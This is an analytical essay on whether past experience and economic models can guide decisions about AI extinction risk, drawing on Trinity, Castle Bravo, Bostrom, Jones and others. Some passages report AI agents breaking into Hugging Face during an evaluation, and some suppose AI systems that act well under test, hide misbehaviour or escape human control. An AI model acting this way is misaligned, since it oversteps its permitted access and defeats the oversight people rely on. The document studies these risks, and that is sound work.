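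Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Saving time does not necessarily lead to more discoveries. About 41 per cent of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that faster work at one stage shifts the delay to later ones, such as testing and checking.

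AI's benefits may well already exceed its recorded harms, but no estimate for AI is as well founded as those for vaccines or oral rehydration. The people who benefit from better forecasts are also mostly not the graduates who can't find jobs.

### Four years without a catastrophe

Payroll records can show a hiring slump within months because firms make thousands of hiring decisions every week. Extinction could happen only once, so the absence of a catastrophe so far is very weak evidence about its probability.

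Surviving four years does little to show whether the risk of AI causing human extinction is 1 per cent a year or one in 10,000. The chance of surviving that long would be about 96 per cent (0.99⁴) at the higher risk and 99.96 per cent at the lower. Someone who began by thinking the two risks equally plausible should now give the lower one a probability of only about 51 per cent.

Even that small change assumes that the risk is the same every year. If the danger comes mainly from superintelligence, the years before anyone builds it provide almost no evidence about how dangerous it would be. Failures of weaker systems can show how people lose control of AI. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But one such incident is not enough to estimate how often the consequences would be catastrophic.

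## Whether past experience can guide decisions about extinction risk

Engineers made boilers and airliners safer by examining the ones that failed, which requires that someone survive to do it. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, argues that people learned to cope with danger by trial and error, from poisonous foods and epidemics to world wars and the Chernobyl nuclear accident. All of these left survivors who could recover and do things differently. He concludes that trial and error cannot work for human extinction. It would also fail after a catastrophe whose survivors might understand the mistake but could never recover from it.

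People can know some things about extinction risks in advance. Astronomers, for example, can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth without waiting for one that kills everybody. But most earlier technologies became safer because people learned from accidents, and nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

### What survivors can learn from having survived

People can only read histories in which humanity survived. Suppose the inhabitants of 1,000 planets develop a technology with a 50 per cent chance of wiping them out, and the inhabitants of another 1,000 develop a harmless one. About 500 of the first group and all of the second survive. Historians on all of the roughly 1,500 surviving planets can truthfully write that no invention has ever destroyed their species, even though about a third of those planets survived by luck.

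A historian who did not know which technology their planet had developed could still infer from its survival that the harmless one was twice as likely, so survival would be weak evidence of safety. Some philosophers reject this inference because the historian could only have observed survival. The disagreement is unresolved, but survival is not strong evidence on either view.

Humanity's past survival is better evidence about old dangers than about new ones. In his 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom accepts that our survival for hundreds of thousands of years is a reason to think natural disasters are unlikely to wipe us out in the next hundred. But our ancestors never faced engineered viruses or superintelligence, so their survival is weak evidence about those risks.

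A long run of bearable losses is also a poor guide to a rare and much larger one. Suppose a technology kills 1,000 people in an ordinary year, and each year also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. There is a 95 per cent chance of getting through the first 50 years without the larger disaster, and recorded deaths would then average 1,000 a year. But the expected number of deaths, which weights each possible outcome by its probability, is about 8 million a year. If engineers made the ordinary accidents 39 times rarer, recorded deaths would fall sharply, but the expected number would hardly change. Past deaths are a much better guide to the danger of cars, because a single crash can kill only a small number of people.

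A sceptic could fairly reply that anyone can imagine a hidden disaster of this kind for any technology. To take the possibility seriously, we need a particular reason to think that the technology could kill everyone, as a group of physicists thought they might have in 1942.

### Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

That summer a small group met at Berkeley to discuss bomb designs. Edward Teller pointed out that an atomic explosion would produce unprecedented heat on Earth, and asked whether it might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to make it fuse too, spreading the fire around the world. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes how Robert Oppenheimer took the idea to his superior, Arthur Compton, while others checked it.

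Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theoretical division. Bethe recalled that he examined the problem, found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and quickly convinced Teller. Emil Konopinski then studied it in more detail at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory.

In 1946 Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up a full calculation of whether a nuclear fire could spread through the air. It can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. The main loss comes from electrons, which take energy from the hot nuclei and radiate it. Air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes. When they were unsure of a number, they deliberately chose one that made the fire seem more likely to spread. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever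 they came close enough to touch.

Even so, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed at extreme temperatures, but heating enough air that far would have taken a bomb larger than 1,000 cubic metres, and another kind of energy loss would then have stopped the reaction. The physicists still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Later physicists ruled the danger out more firmly. According to a 1979 calculation, igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons even if they held twenty times as much deuterium, the form of hydrogen that fuses most easily.

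The 1946 report came a year after the first atomic test, Trinity, and it is unclear how closely it matches the earlier calculations. Bethe said he had been completely certain before the test that the atmosphere would not ignite, and had worried only that the bomb might fizzle. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* also reports that physicists already knew ignition was impossible when Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on it. James Conant, a senior official watching the test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted much longer than he expected.

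Compton is the source of a well-known story that the physicists accepted a small risk of destroying the world. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which he said it would have been "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take that chance. According to Horgan, Buck wrote that Compton approved the test after calculating odds of slightly less than one in three million. Nautilus instead reports that he set a limit beforehand and would go ahead only if the odds were below three in a million, a figure nine times as high. Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that there had been no chance at all. The 1946 report compares energy gains with losses and does not derive a probability. The story is therefore poor evidence that anyone formally set an acceptable risk of ending the world.

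In 1991, Bethe called the idea that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere "absolute nonsense", but Bethe (1946), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had described the public's concern as "very well taken". The two remarks are consistent because the question was a good one and the answer was reassuring. It is encouraging that the physicists reached that answer without trial and error, but they could do so only because they already had a well-tested theory of how nuclei and radiation behave.

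Ord is less impressed with how the scientists checked whether the bomb was safe to detonate. Wartime secrecy prevented outside review, and the scientists wanted their country to have the bomb, which gave them a motive to conclude that it was safe. He suggests that the project could have appointed one team to argue against going ahead and another to repeat the analysis independently. He also doubts that a few scientists in one country had the right to decide for everyone else.

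### Castle Bravo and mistaken calculations

A reassuring calculation can itself be wrong, and Bostrom argues that this is often the larger part of a very small risk. The total probability of catastrophe has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe if sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe if flawed)

Suppose physicists calculate a three in a million risk of catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if they have. The possible mistake adds ten in a million, so it accounts for more than three-quarters of the total risk of about thirteen in a million. Having other people check the work would reduce the risk more than calculating the original figure to another decimal place.

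Nine years after Trinity, American bomb designers seriously underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, which they tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954. Nuclear Weapon Archive reports that they expected 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the yield was 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. According to Ord, the designers had assumed that one of them, lithium-7, would contribute no energy, but it contributed more than the other. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the error to the lithium fuel, although the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) notes that the full explanation remains classified.

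The explosion covered inhabited islands in radioactive fallout. American officials evacuated 236 Marshall Islanders, but took two days to evacuate the worst-affected atolls. The fallout also reached 23 Japanese fishermen whose boat was 14 miles outside the official danger area, and one of them died that September.

Ord argues that before the Trinity test, people should have demanded less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in the ignition calculation. Yet Los Alamos scientists later made such an error when designing the Bravo bomb, a somewhat similar problem that they had worked on for longer and with more knowledge. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the Bravo designers were making a best estimate, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues deliberately exaggerated the danger. But exaggerating the known reactions does not protect against overlooking another one, as the Bravo designers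 did.

Weapons designers and governments could learn from the miscalculation in the Bravo nuclear test because its effects, though terrible for the islanders, were limited. Lithium-7 became a standard ingredient of American hydrogen bombs, and the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests. If scientists had been similarly wrong that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere, nobody would have survived to learn from the mistake.

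Nuclear war has been a larger danger than ignition of the atmosphere ever was, and the long peace between nuclear powers is only modestly reassuring. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year since then, the chance of avoiding war for the whole period would still have been 46 per cent. Survivorship bias distorts this evidence less than it distorts evidence about extinction, because most nuclear wars would leave people to record them.

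Some AI researchers want developers to make a calculation like the one before Trinity. *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) describes a proposal by the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students that developers calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI would escape human control. Tegmark's own calculation gave a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. Making the calculation may at least force developers to state their assumptions. But no theory of how superintelligent systems would behave is nearly as well tested as nuclear physics, so the result depends far more on those assumptions than the Trinity calculation did.

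### The vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom published a more general argument, the "vulnerable world hypothesis". He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do both good and harm. A black ball is an invention that would destroy civilisation in a world where governments can't reliably stop individuals or one another from using it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, but Bostrom thinks this is mostly luck.

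Nuclear weapons are his main example of that luck. They need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. Enriching uranium took about 60 per cent of the American bomb project's budget, according to Ord. No physicist in 1930 could have known that ordinary materials would not be enough. If anyone could have made a bomb at home from them, a few murderous people could have destroyed many cities.

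Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for cheap, simple instructions that would let a small group with an ordinary education do catastrophic damage. He expects people to discover some eventually, and thinks superintelligence would make this happen sooner. He also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's more hopeful remark from 1955 that humanity "seems to have a congenital ability to come through" such tests. Survivorship bias weakens that reassurance, since a species without this ability would not have survived to make the observation.

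The vulnerable-world argument has weaknesses too. Nielsen admits that whether a discovery is ruinous depends on the defences people already have. A virus is much less dangerous if a vaccine comes first. He also declines to argue in detail that recipes for ruin exist, and says that people's views on this tend to follow the intuitions of their profession. Superintelligence raises a further difficulty, because any route to disaster that a person can describe in detail did not take superhuman intelligence to find. This explains why believers rarely satisfy sceptics who ask for specifics, but it also makes their claim hard to test.

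Bostrom thinks a vulnerable world might need far more surveillance and much stronger global government to prevent catastrophe. Those powers could be dangerous too, because a tyranny that held them might be impossible to remove.

### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen (2023) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. When people began using printing or fossil fuels, nobody had much idea what would follow. The printing press helped bring about the scientific revolution, and perhaps also Europe's wars of religion and the spread of Lenin's and Hitler's writings. Yet he says anyone redoing history would "take the printing press in a heartbeat". He thinks the right attitude to AI is "radical agnosticism", and he considers every specific scenario unlikely, including extinction. He also distrusts long chains of argument about doom, because destruction is easier to describe than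 the many ways people might adapt, so those who keep arguing about it become more and more pessimistic.

Cowen's other main argument is that "ongoing stasis" is not available. He thinks American dominance and slow technological change were going to end anyway, and that countries that can't agree on trade or stop the war in Ukraine will not agree to stop AI. In his view, a country that held back would face the upheaval without the benefits, which might include help against other existential risks. He does not oppose precautions, and has funded research on making AI systems do what people intend.

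Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "it will be fine" does not follow from "we have no idea what will happen". In his example, astronomers see a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching. People could list a hundred things the aliens might want, only one of which is killing everyone. That would not make the risk 1 per cent, because the possibilities need not be equally likely and anyone could add more. Alexander put the chance that AI would cause extinction at 33 per cent, and complained that Cowen had avoided giving any number by calling it a "distant possibility".

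This is a good objection to part of Cowen's essay, because someone who knows nothing about the odds can't also know that they are low. But it doesn't apply to the argument about stasis, which could be right even if the risk is high.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disputes that such changes are unpredictable. People in the early Industrial Revolution could not have foreseen the details, but he thinks they could have predicted that industrial countries would dominate the others. He thinks it is similarly foreseeable that machines much smarter and faster than people would end up in control, since control is useful for almost any goal. He agrees with Cowen about printing and nearly every other past invention, but thinks AI is different because those inventions were tools with no aims of their own.

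Mowshowitz also distinguishes what people can prevent from what they should expect. If everyone must eventually board a plane that may not land safely, that is a reason to work on the plane first, but having to board doesn't make a safe landing more likely. He might still be wrong about superintelligence. His prediction assumes that such systems would pursue goals people did not intend and that nobody could stop them. The printing press and the steam engine provide no evidence about either assumption.

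### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more detailed reason for optimism than Cowen's. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and spreading those products through the economy. The last stage is slow. Electric motors, for example, took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise production around them. Hospitals and banks have good reason to adopt AI even more slowly, since their mistakes can do serious harm and regulators are watching. If AI spreads like this, people will discover and correct its failures while it has little power, before relying on it for more. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control through ordinary measures, such as monitoring AI systems and limiting what they can access.

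On this view, trial and error still works because no single failure is large enough to end the process. Recent evidence partly supports this view. Most firms in the Banque de France's survey already used generative AI, but most of those had not yet seen productivity gains. Firms seem to adopt AI faster than they reorganise around it.

But slow adoption protects people only from harms that result from adoption. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a cybersecurity evaluation, and the harm did not depend on any hospital or bank having adopted them. If a developer could lose control of a very capable system during testing, its future customers' caution would come too late. Mowshowitz therefore disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor largely about whether a system could become extremely powerful before many people had used it.

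### Smaller failures as warnings

Even if nobody can learn from extinction, people may learn from lesser failures with similar causes. The July 2026 break-in was such a failure. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation of the agents' behaviour in August. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Outsiders thus had evidence to examine, and the company had a financial reason to improve. Boiler safety began to improve in a similar way, though neither an investigation nor a lawsuit guarantees a lasting correction.

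A small failure is a useful warning only if the larger failure would have the same cause. People learned a good deal about fallout from the Castle Bravo nuclear test, but almost nothing about how to prevent a nuclear war. AI developers can study a weak system that misbehaves because they can catch it, but a more capable one might recognise a test and behave well until it had a real opportunity to misbehave. If developers train away each bad behaviour they notice, they might remove its cause, or they might only teach the system to hide the behaviour. Small failures are still worth studying, but a year without any detected could mean either that the systems had become safer or that people had become worse at detecting failures.

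### Past inventions or a more capable species

People who appeal to history have to choose which class of past events AI belongs to. Alexander counts perhaps a hundred major inventions since farming, none of which killed everyone, so the extinction rate appears to be about zero. But he also counts about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent human species arose and, he says, wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a rate of about 100 per cent. He calls trading such comparisons "reference class tennis" and thinks nobody can win it without arguing for one class over another.

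The record of past inventions can't rule out a 1 per cent risk of extinction from the next one. If each of a hundred inventions had carried that risk, humanity would still have had a 37 per cent chance of surviving them all. For 8 billion people, a 1 per cent risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths. We can be confident that bicycles carried a much smaller risk, but only because we understand bicycles.

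The comparison with earlier human species is weaker. Some lived alongside their successors for a very long time, and Neanderthals had children with modern humans, so it is too simple to say they were wiped out. Greater intelligence also does not always lead to extermination. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, and mice are still common. Earlier human species also did not design their successors and could not test them or switch them off.

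That last difference matters most for choosing between the comparisons. AI will have more in common with past inventions if developers can still stop and correct AI systems as these become more capable than people. Otherwise, the fate of the Neanderthals will be the closer parallel.

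## Economic models of how much extinction risk progress is worth

Economists have tried to calculate how much extinction risk would be worth taking for the benefits of AI. They mostly take the risk as given. They suppose that AI makes people richer or healthier if it goes well and kills everyone if it goes badly, then look for the probability of disaster at which going ahead stops being worthwhile. Their answers range from about 0.001 per cent to 97 per cent. This range is too wide to guide anyone, but the models make it easier to see which assumptions cause the disagreement.

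### The price of a year of life

Comparing lives with goods requires a dollar value for a life, and governments already use one, called the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people each pay $100 for a safety measure that cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so they value a statistical life at $10 million. US agencies use roughly this figure to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It reflects what people pay to avoid small risks, not the sum for which anyone would agree to die, so economists are extrapolating when they apply it to a large chance of extinction.

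In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) divides this $10 million figure by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 for a year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 worth of goods and services a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

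In Jones's simpler model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year that it runs. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Society chooses T to get the highest expected welfare:

expected welfare = e^(−δT) × u(c₀ × e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the benefit a person gets from a year of life with consumption c, and death counts as zero. One more year of AI raises consumption by the fraction g, but with probability δ people lose everything. The extra year is worth the risk as long as

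δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)

u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption, so v(c) is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. This value starts at 6. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them, so v(c) rises. Society should stop the AI when v(c) reaches g ÷ δ.

If g is 10 per cent and δ is 1 per cent, the first year of AI brings a gain of 10 per cent of a year's consumption. The expected loss is 6 per cent of a year's consumption, because v(c) is six years' consumption and there is a 1 per cent chance of losing it. Society should go ahead with AI until v(c) reaches 10, when the expected loss equals the gain. How long this takes depends on the risk-aversion coefficient, γ, which measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer.

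When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same benefit. If today's consumption is set to 1, v(c) equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of c, so it reaches 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. At 10 per cent growth a year, that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, so society accepts a 33 per cent risk of extinction.

When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much benefit as the one before. v(c) equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by 57 per cent, so society runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4 per cent risk of extinction. When γ is 3, society stops the AI after 2.4 years and accepts a 2 per cent risk.

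If δ is 2 per cent, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of a year's consumption, while the gain is only 10 per cent, so society never starts, whatever the value of γ. Jones says both risk figures are made up. The 10 per cent growth rate is also deliberately generous, since American incomes have grown by about 2 per cent a year over the past 150 years.

People with different incomes would also choose differently. When γ is 2, someone with half the average American's consumption values a year of life at only 2.5 times their yearly consumption. They would want the AI to run for about five years even at the 2 per cent risk, while the average American would not want it to run at all.

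### Why longer lives count for more than extra goods

In Jones's second model, society chooses once between 2 per cent growth without AI and 10 per cent growth with it, where AI carries a one-time risk of extinction at the start. The table gives the highest risk worth taking, in per cent.

| γ | Faster growth | Infinite consumption | Faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0 | 93.4 | 57.2 |
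| 2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 29.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 26.5 |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is barely worth more than fast growth. The benefit from consumption has a ceiling, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. This ceiling doesn't limit the benefit of longer lives, because someone who lives twice as long can enjoy a high standard of living for twice as many years.

Most of the 29 per cent comes from longer lives. Jones discounts future years by 1 per cent a year for impatience and another 1 per cent for the chance of dying. If AI halves the death rate, the combined rate falls from 2 per cent to 1.5. A steady stream of benefits is worth its yearly amount divided by this rate, so life without AI is worth 75 per cent (1.5 ÷ 2) as much as life with it. People should accept a 25 per cent risk for the longer lives alone, and faster growth adds the remaining 4 points.

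This assumes that only AI could halve the death rate. If medicine would have halved it without AI, AI contributes only growth, and the tolerable risk for γ = 2 falls back to about 4 per cent.

### A much lower threshold

A similar model gives far lower thresholds. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. In their main case, with γ at 1.5 and a 3 per cent discount rate, the highest tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 0.28 per cent. It rises to 45 per cent when γ is 1 and falls to about 0.001 per cent when γ is 2. They prefer a γ above 1 because most estimates based on people's behaviour are in that range.

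The 0.28 per cent depends on an implausible value of life. Their results imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that is about $17 million per year of life. The value is so high because they assume that life is worth nothing at a bare subsistence level, and their results imply that average consumption is about 47,000 times that level. If we change only the value of a year of life, to Jones's six, the tolerable risk rises to about 16 per cent.

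Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption people would give up to avoid extinction. Even when γ is 1, they would give up 87.5 per cent of it every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because with 30 per cent growth consumption increases eightfold in about seven years, so people would get rich about seven years later than they otherwise would.

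Because the main case discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, society would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it took at least 196 years to do so. Everything that happens after that date has only 0.28 per cent of the total weight.

### Bostrom's 97 per cent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) arrives at a far higher number by counting years of life. He takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of people now alive matter. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness, since everyone alive is going to die anyway.

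He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would cure ageing. If everyone then kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year, they would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The threshold for x is 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the threshold would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. The 97 per cent figure therefore depends on a cure for ageing that reaches everyone.

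The 97 per cent threshold also depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to a year now. With a 3 per cent discount rate, which Bostrom uses later in the paper, 40 expected years are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth only about 33. The threshold then falls to 44 per cent. It would rise again if life after superintelligence were much better as well as longer.

Counting expected years of life also leaves out who gets them. Bostrom notes that x can stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 96 per cent of humanity would then pass the test, because the survivors' 1,400 years each would average 56 years per person alive before the launch. Whether anyone could fairly impose that on the people who died is a separate moral question. Jones's model has the same feature, and he acknowledges that many people think a 10 per cent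 chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population.

### Waiting for safer AI

So far, the choice has been to launch now or never. Bostrom's next model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer, though some die waiting. The risk at launch starts at p₀ and declines at a rate r. People die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 a year after a successful one.

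Waiting a little longer has two benefits: the launch becomes safer, and people live a little more of their ordinary lives. The cost is that a fraction m₀ of them die each year and lose their chance of a very long life. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

The best delay is the time it takes to get there:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. It produces these delays:

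| Yearly fall in the remaining risk | Best delay, 20% initial risk | Best delay, 50% initial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none |
| 10% | 0.7 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are justified when the risk of extinction falls at a moderate rate, because waiting is pointless if the risk falls very slowly and soon becomes unnecessary if it falls very fast. With an initial risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, people should wait 9.4 years, by which time about a fifth of them would have died, and then accept a 19 per cent chance of extinction.

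These delays are probably too short, because Bostrom's constant death rate overstates how many people would die while waiting. A rate of 1 in 40 gives the right average remaining life, but it means that 2.5 per cent of people die every year from the start. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the population a year. If the rate stayed that low, the best delay in the example would be nearly 20 years. The rate would rise as the people now alive grew older, so the best delay is somewhere between 9 and 20 years.

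A 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the delay in the example from 9.4 to 11.3 years, because the distant years that people might gain count for less. A large improvement in the quality of life after the launch shortens the delay. Old and ill people have more reason to hurry than young and healthy ones.

Progress against ageing without superintelligence would justify a longer wait. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, the best delay in the example would rise from 9.4 to 15.3 years. Bostrom considers such a breakthrough but does not estimate how likely one is, and his main results leave it out. Those results may therefore overstate the case for haste, especially for young people, who have decades in which a treatment might arrive.

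Bostrom also expects safety research to advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can test the system itself. Waiting a few months at that point might reduce the risk more than waiting several years beforehand, so he recommends moving quickly to that stage and then pausing briefly before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that a badly managed pause could drive development into secret or military projects, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

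A pause at the end would not protect people from earlier accidents. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) replaces the single launch with a series of increasingly strong systems. In this model, building each stronger system adds danger, and so does every month that existing systems remain in use. A halt to development removes the danger from building new systems while it lasts, but not the danger from using existing ones.

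In Gan's main scenario, a developer working at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe along the way. A regulator caps the monthly risk but allows no more than 12 months of delay, because a rival would catch up after about a year. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original path. Its computing power quadruples every year, so after a year it can match its original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use much of the rest for more safety research.

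In the scenario, delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 per cent, and over five years customers lose 13 per cent of the value of the developer's services. But if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no plan can meet both the risk cap and the deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity. The scenario's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the fall in risk illustrates how much delay might achieve and is not an estimate.

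### Whether faster growth could make people safer

Most of these models treat a world without advanced AI as safe from extinction, but nuclear weapons already exist. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress can reduce the total risk by getting humanity through a dangerous period sooner.

If people spend 50 years with weapons they cannot yet defend against, and each year carries a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction, the total risk is 4.9 per cent. If they develop defences in half the time, the total falls to 2.5 per cent. Richer societies may also spend more on safety, so the yearly risk could first rise with wealth and then fall. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

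The argument works for state risk, which builds up for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, but not for transition risk, which comes from taking a particular step, such as switching on a new kind of AI. Taking that step earlier leaves its risk unchanged, and preparing for it in a hurry could increase the risk. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth raises transition risk if doing experiments at twice the speed more than doubles the danger. Their 2024 argument is also about speeding up all technology equally, including defences, so it gives much less support to speeding up AI alone.

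*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the total risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century, so delaying AI by a year adds a risk of 0.0001 per cent. If that year allowed safety researchers to lower the risk from AI by 1 per cent, the reduction would be 10,000 times the added risk. For nuclear war, where the risk is about 1 in 1,000 per century, the reduction would still be 1,000 times the added risk. The 1 per cent is an assumption, but the reduction would still outweigh the added risk if the true figure were much lower.

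*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) is more optimistic about progress in biology. It assigns a 25 per cent chance that experts are right about how dangerous new biology could be, a 50 per cent chance that faster science could still affect when the danger begins, and a 50 per cent chance that faster science could not also bring humanity to safety sooner. Multiplying these gives a 6.25 per cent chance that faster science makes extinction meaningfully more likely. The paper concludes that people can pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals. But that chance could still matter a great deal, depending on how large the increase in extinction risk would be.

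Ord asks what progress is worth if it brings humanity's end closer. For example, quality of life might rise by one point a year, from 1 in the first year to 100 in the hundredth, after which humanity dies out. If all progress came a year earlier, the effect would depend on the cause of extinction. An asteroid would still hit on the same date, so people would skip the year worth 1 and gain one worth 101 at the end, a net gain of 100 points. But if humanity destroys itself with a technology that it reaches at level 100, extinction would also come a year sooner, and people would lose the year worth 1 and gain nothing.

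In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) concludes that we know too little about this connection to say whether general progress is good overall. He would rather change which technologies come first. In a passage quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, he adds that economists have overlooked the problem because discounting makes it seem better to get good things sooner, even if people get fewer of them. The society that accepted certain extinction after 196 years is an extreme example.

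### Counting future people

Bostrom's threshold gives no value to people not yet alive. On the impersonal view, they count too. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years at its present size, there are about 10,000 years of future life for each person alive today. Adding these to both sides of his comparison cuts the threshold from 97 to 12 per cent. With a million years, it falls to 0.14 per cent.

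These figures assume that superintelligence would do nothing for future people. Jones shows that without this assumption, even the impersonal view can permit large gambles. If each generation is the same size and AI doubles everyone's lifespan, the total number of years lived also doubles, so someone who counts all generations equally would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

Waiting is much more attractive to someone who cares about the next 10,000 years. If waiting 50 years would reduce the extinction risk from 10 to 1 per cent, it would delay the benefits for 0.5 per cent of that time and raise humanity's chance of surviving by 9 percentage points. Many people now alive would die during the wait, which is why it looks so bad on the person-affecting view. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI while its risk can still be reduced, and says his calculations apply once the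 risk can't fall any further.

### How much to spend on safety

Governments can also use the value of a statistical life to work out how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates that at $10 million a life, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. That is more than the country's annual output per person, which is about $85,000. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent.

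The amount people should spend on reducing a risk can differ from what they would pay to eliminate it, because the spending may not work. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would lower it only from 1 to 0.75 per cent. Even so, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for ten years. If people also care about a future generation as large as the present one, the figure rises to 29.5 per cent.

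Jones then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 per cent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output, but in a third of the runs it was zero. In his main case, optimal spending falls to zero if the spending is five times less effective. The case for spending something is strong if there are useful measures to fund, but nobody knows how much another billion dollars would lower the risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones (2025) calls a smaller sum straightforward to justify, $100 billion a year, or about a third of 1 per cent of American output.

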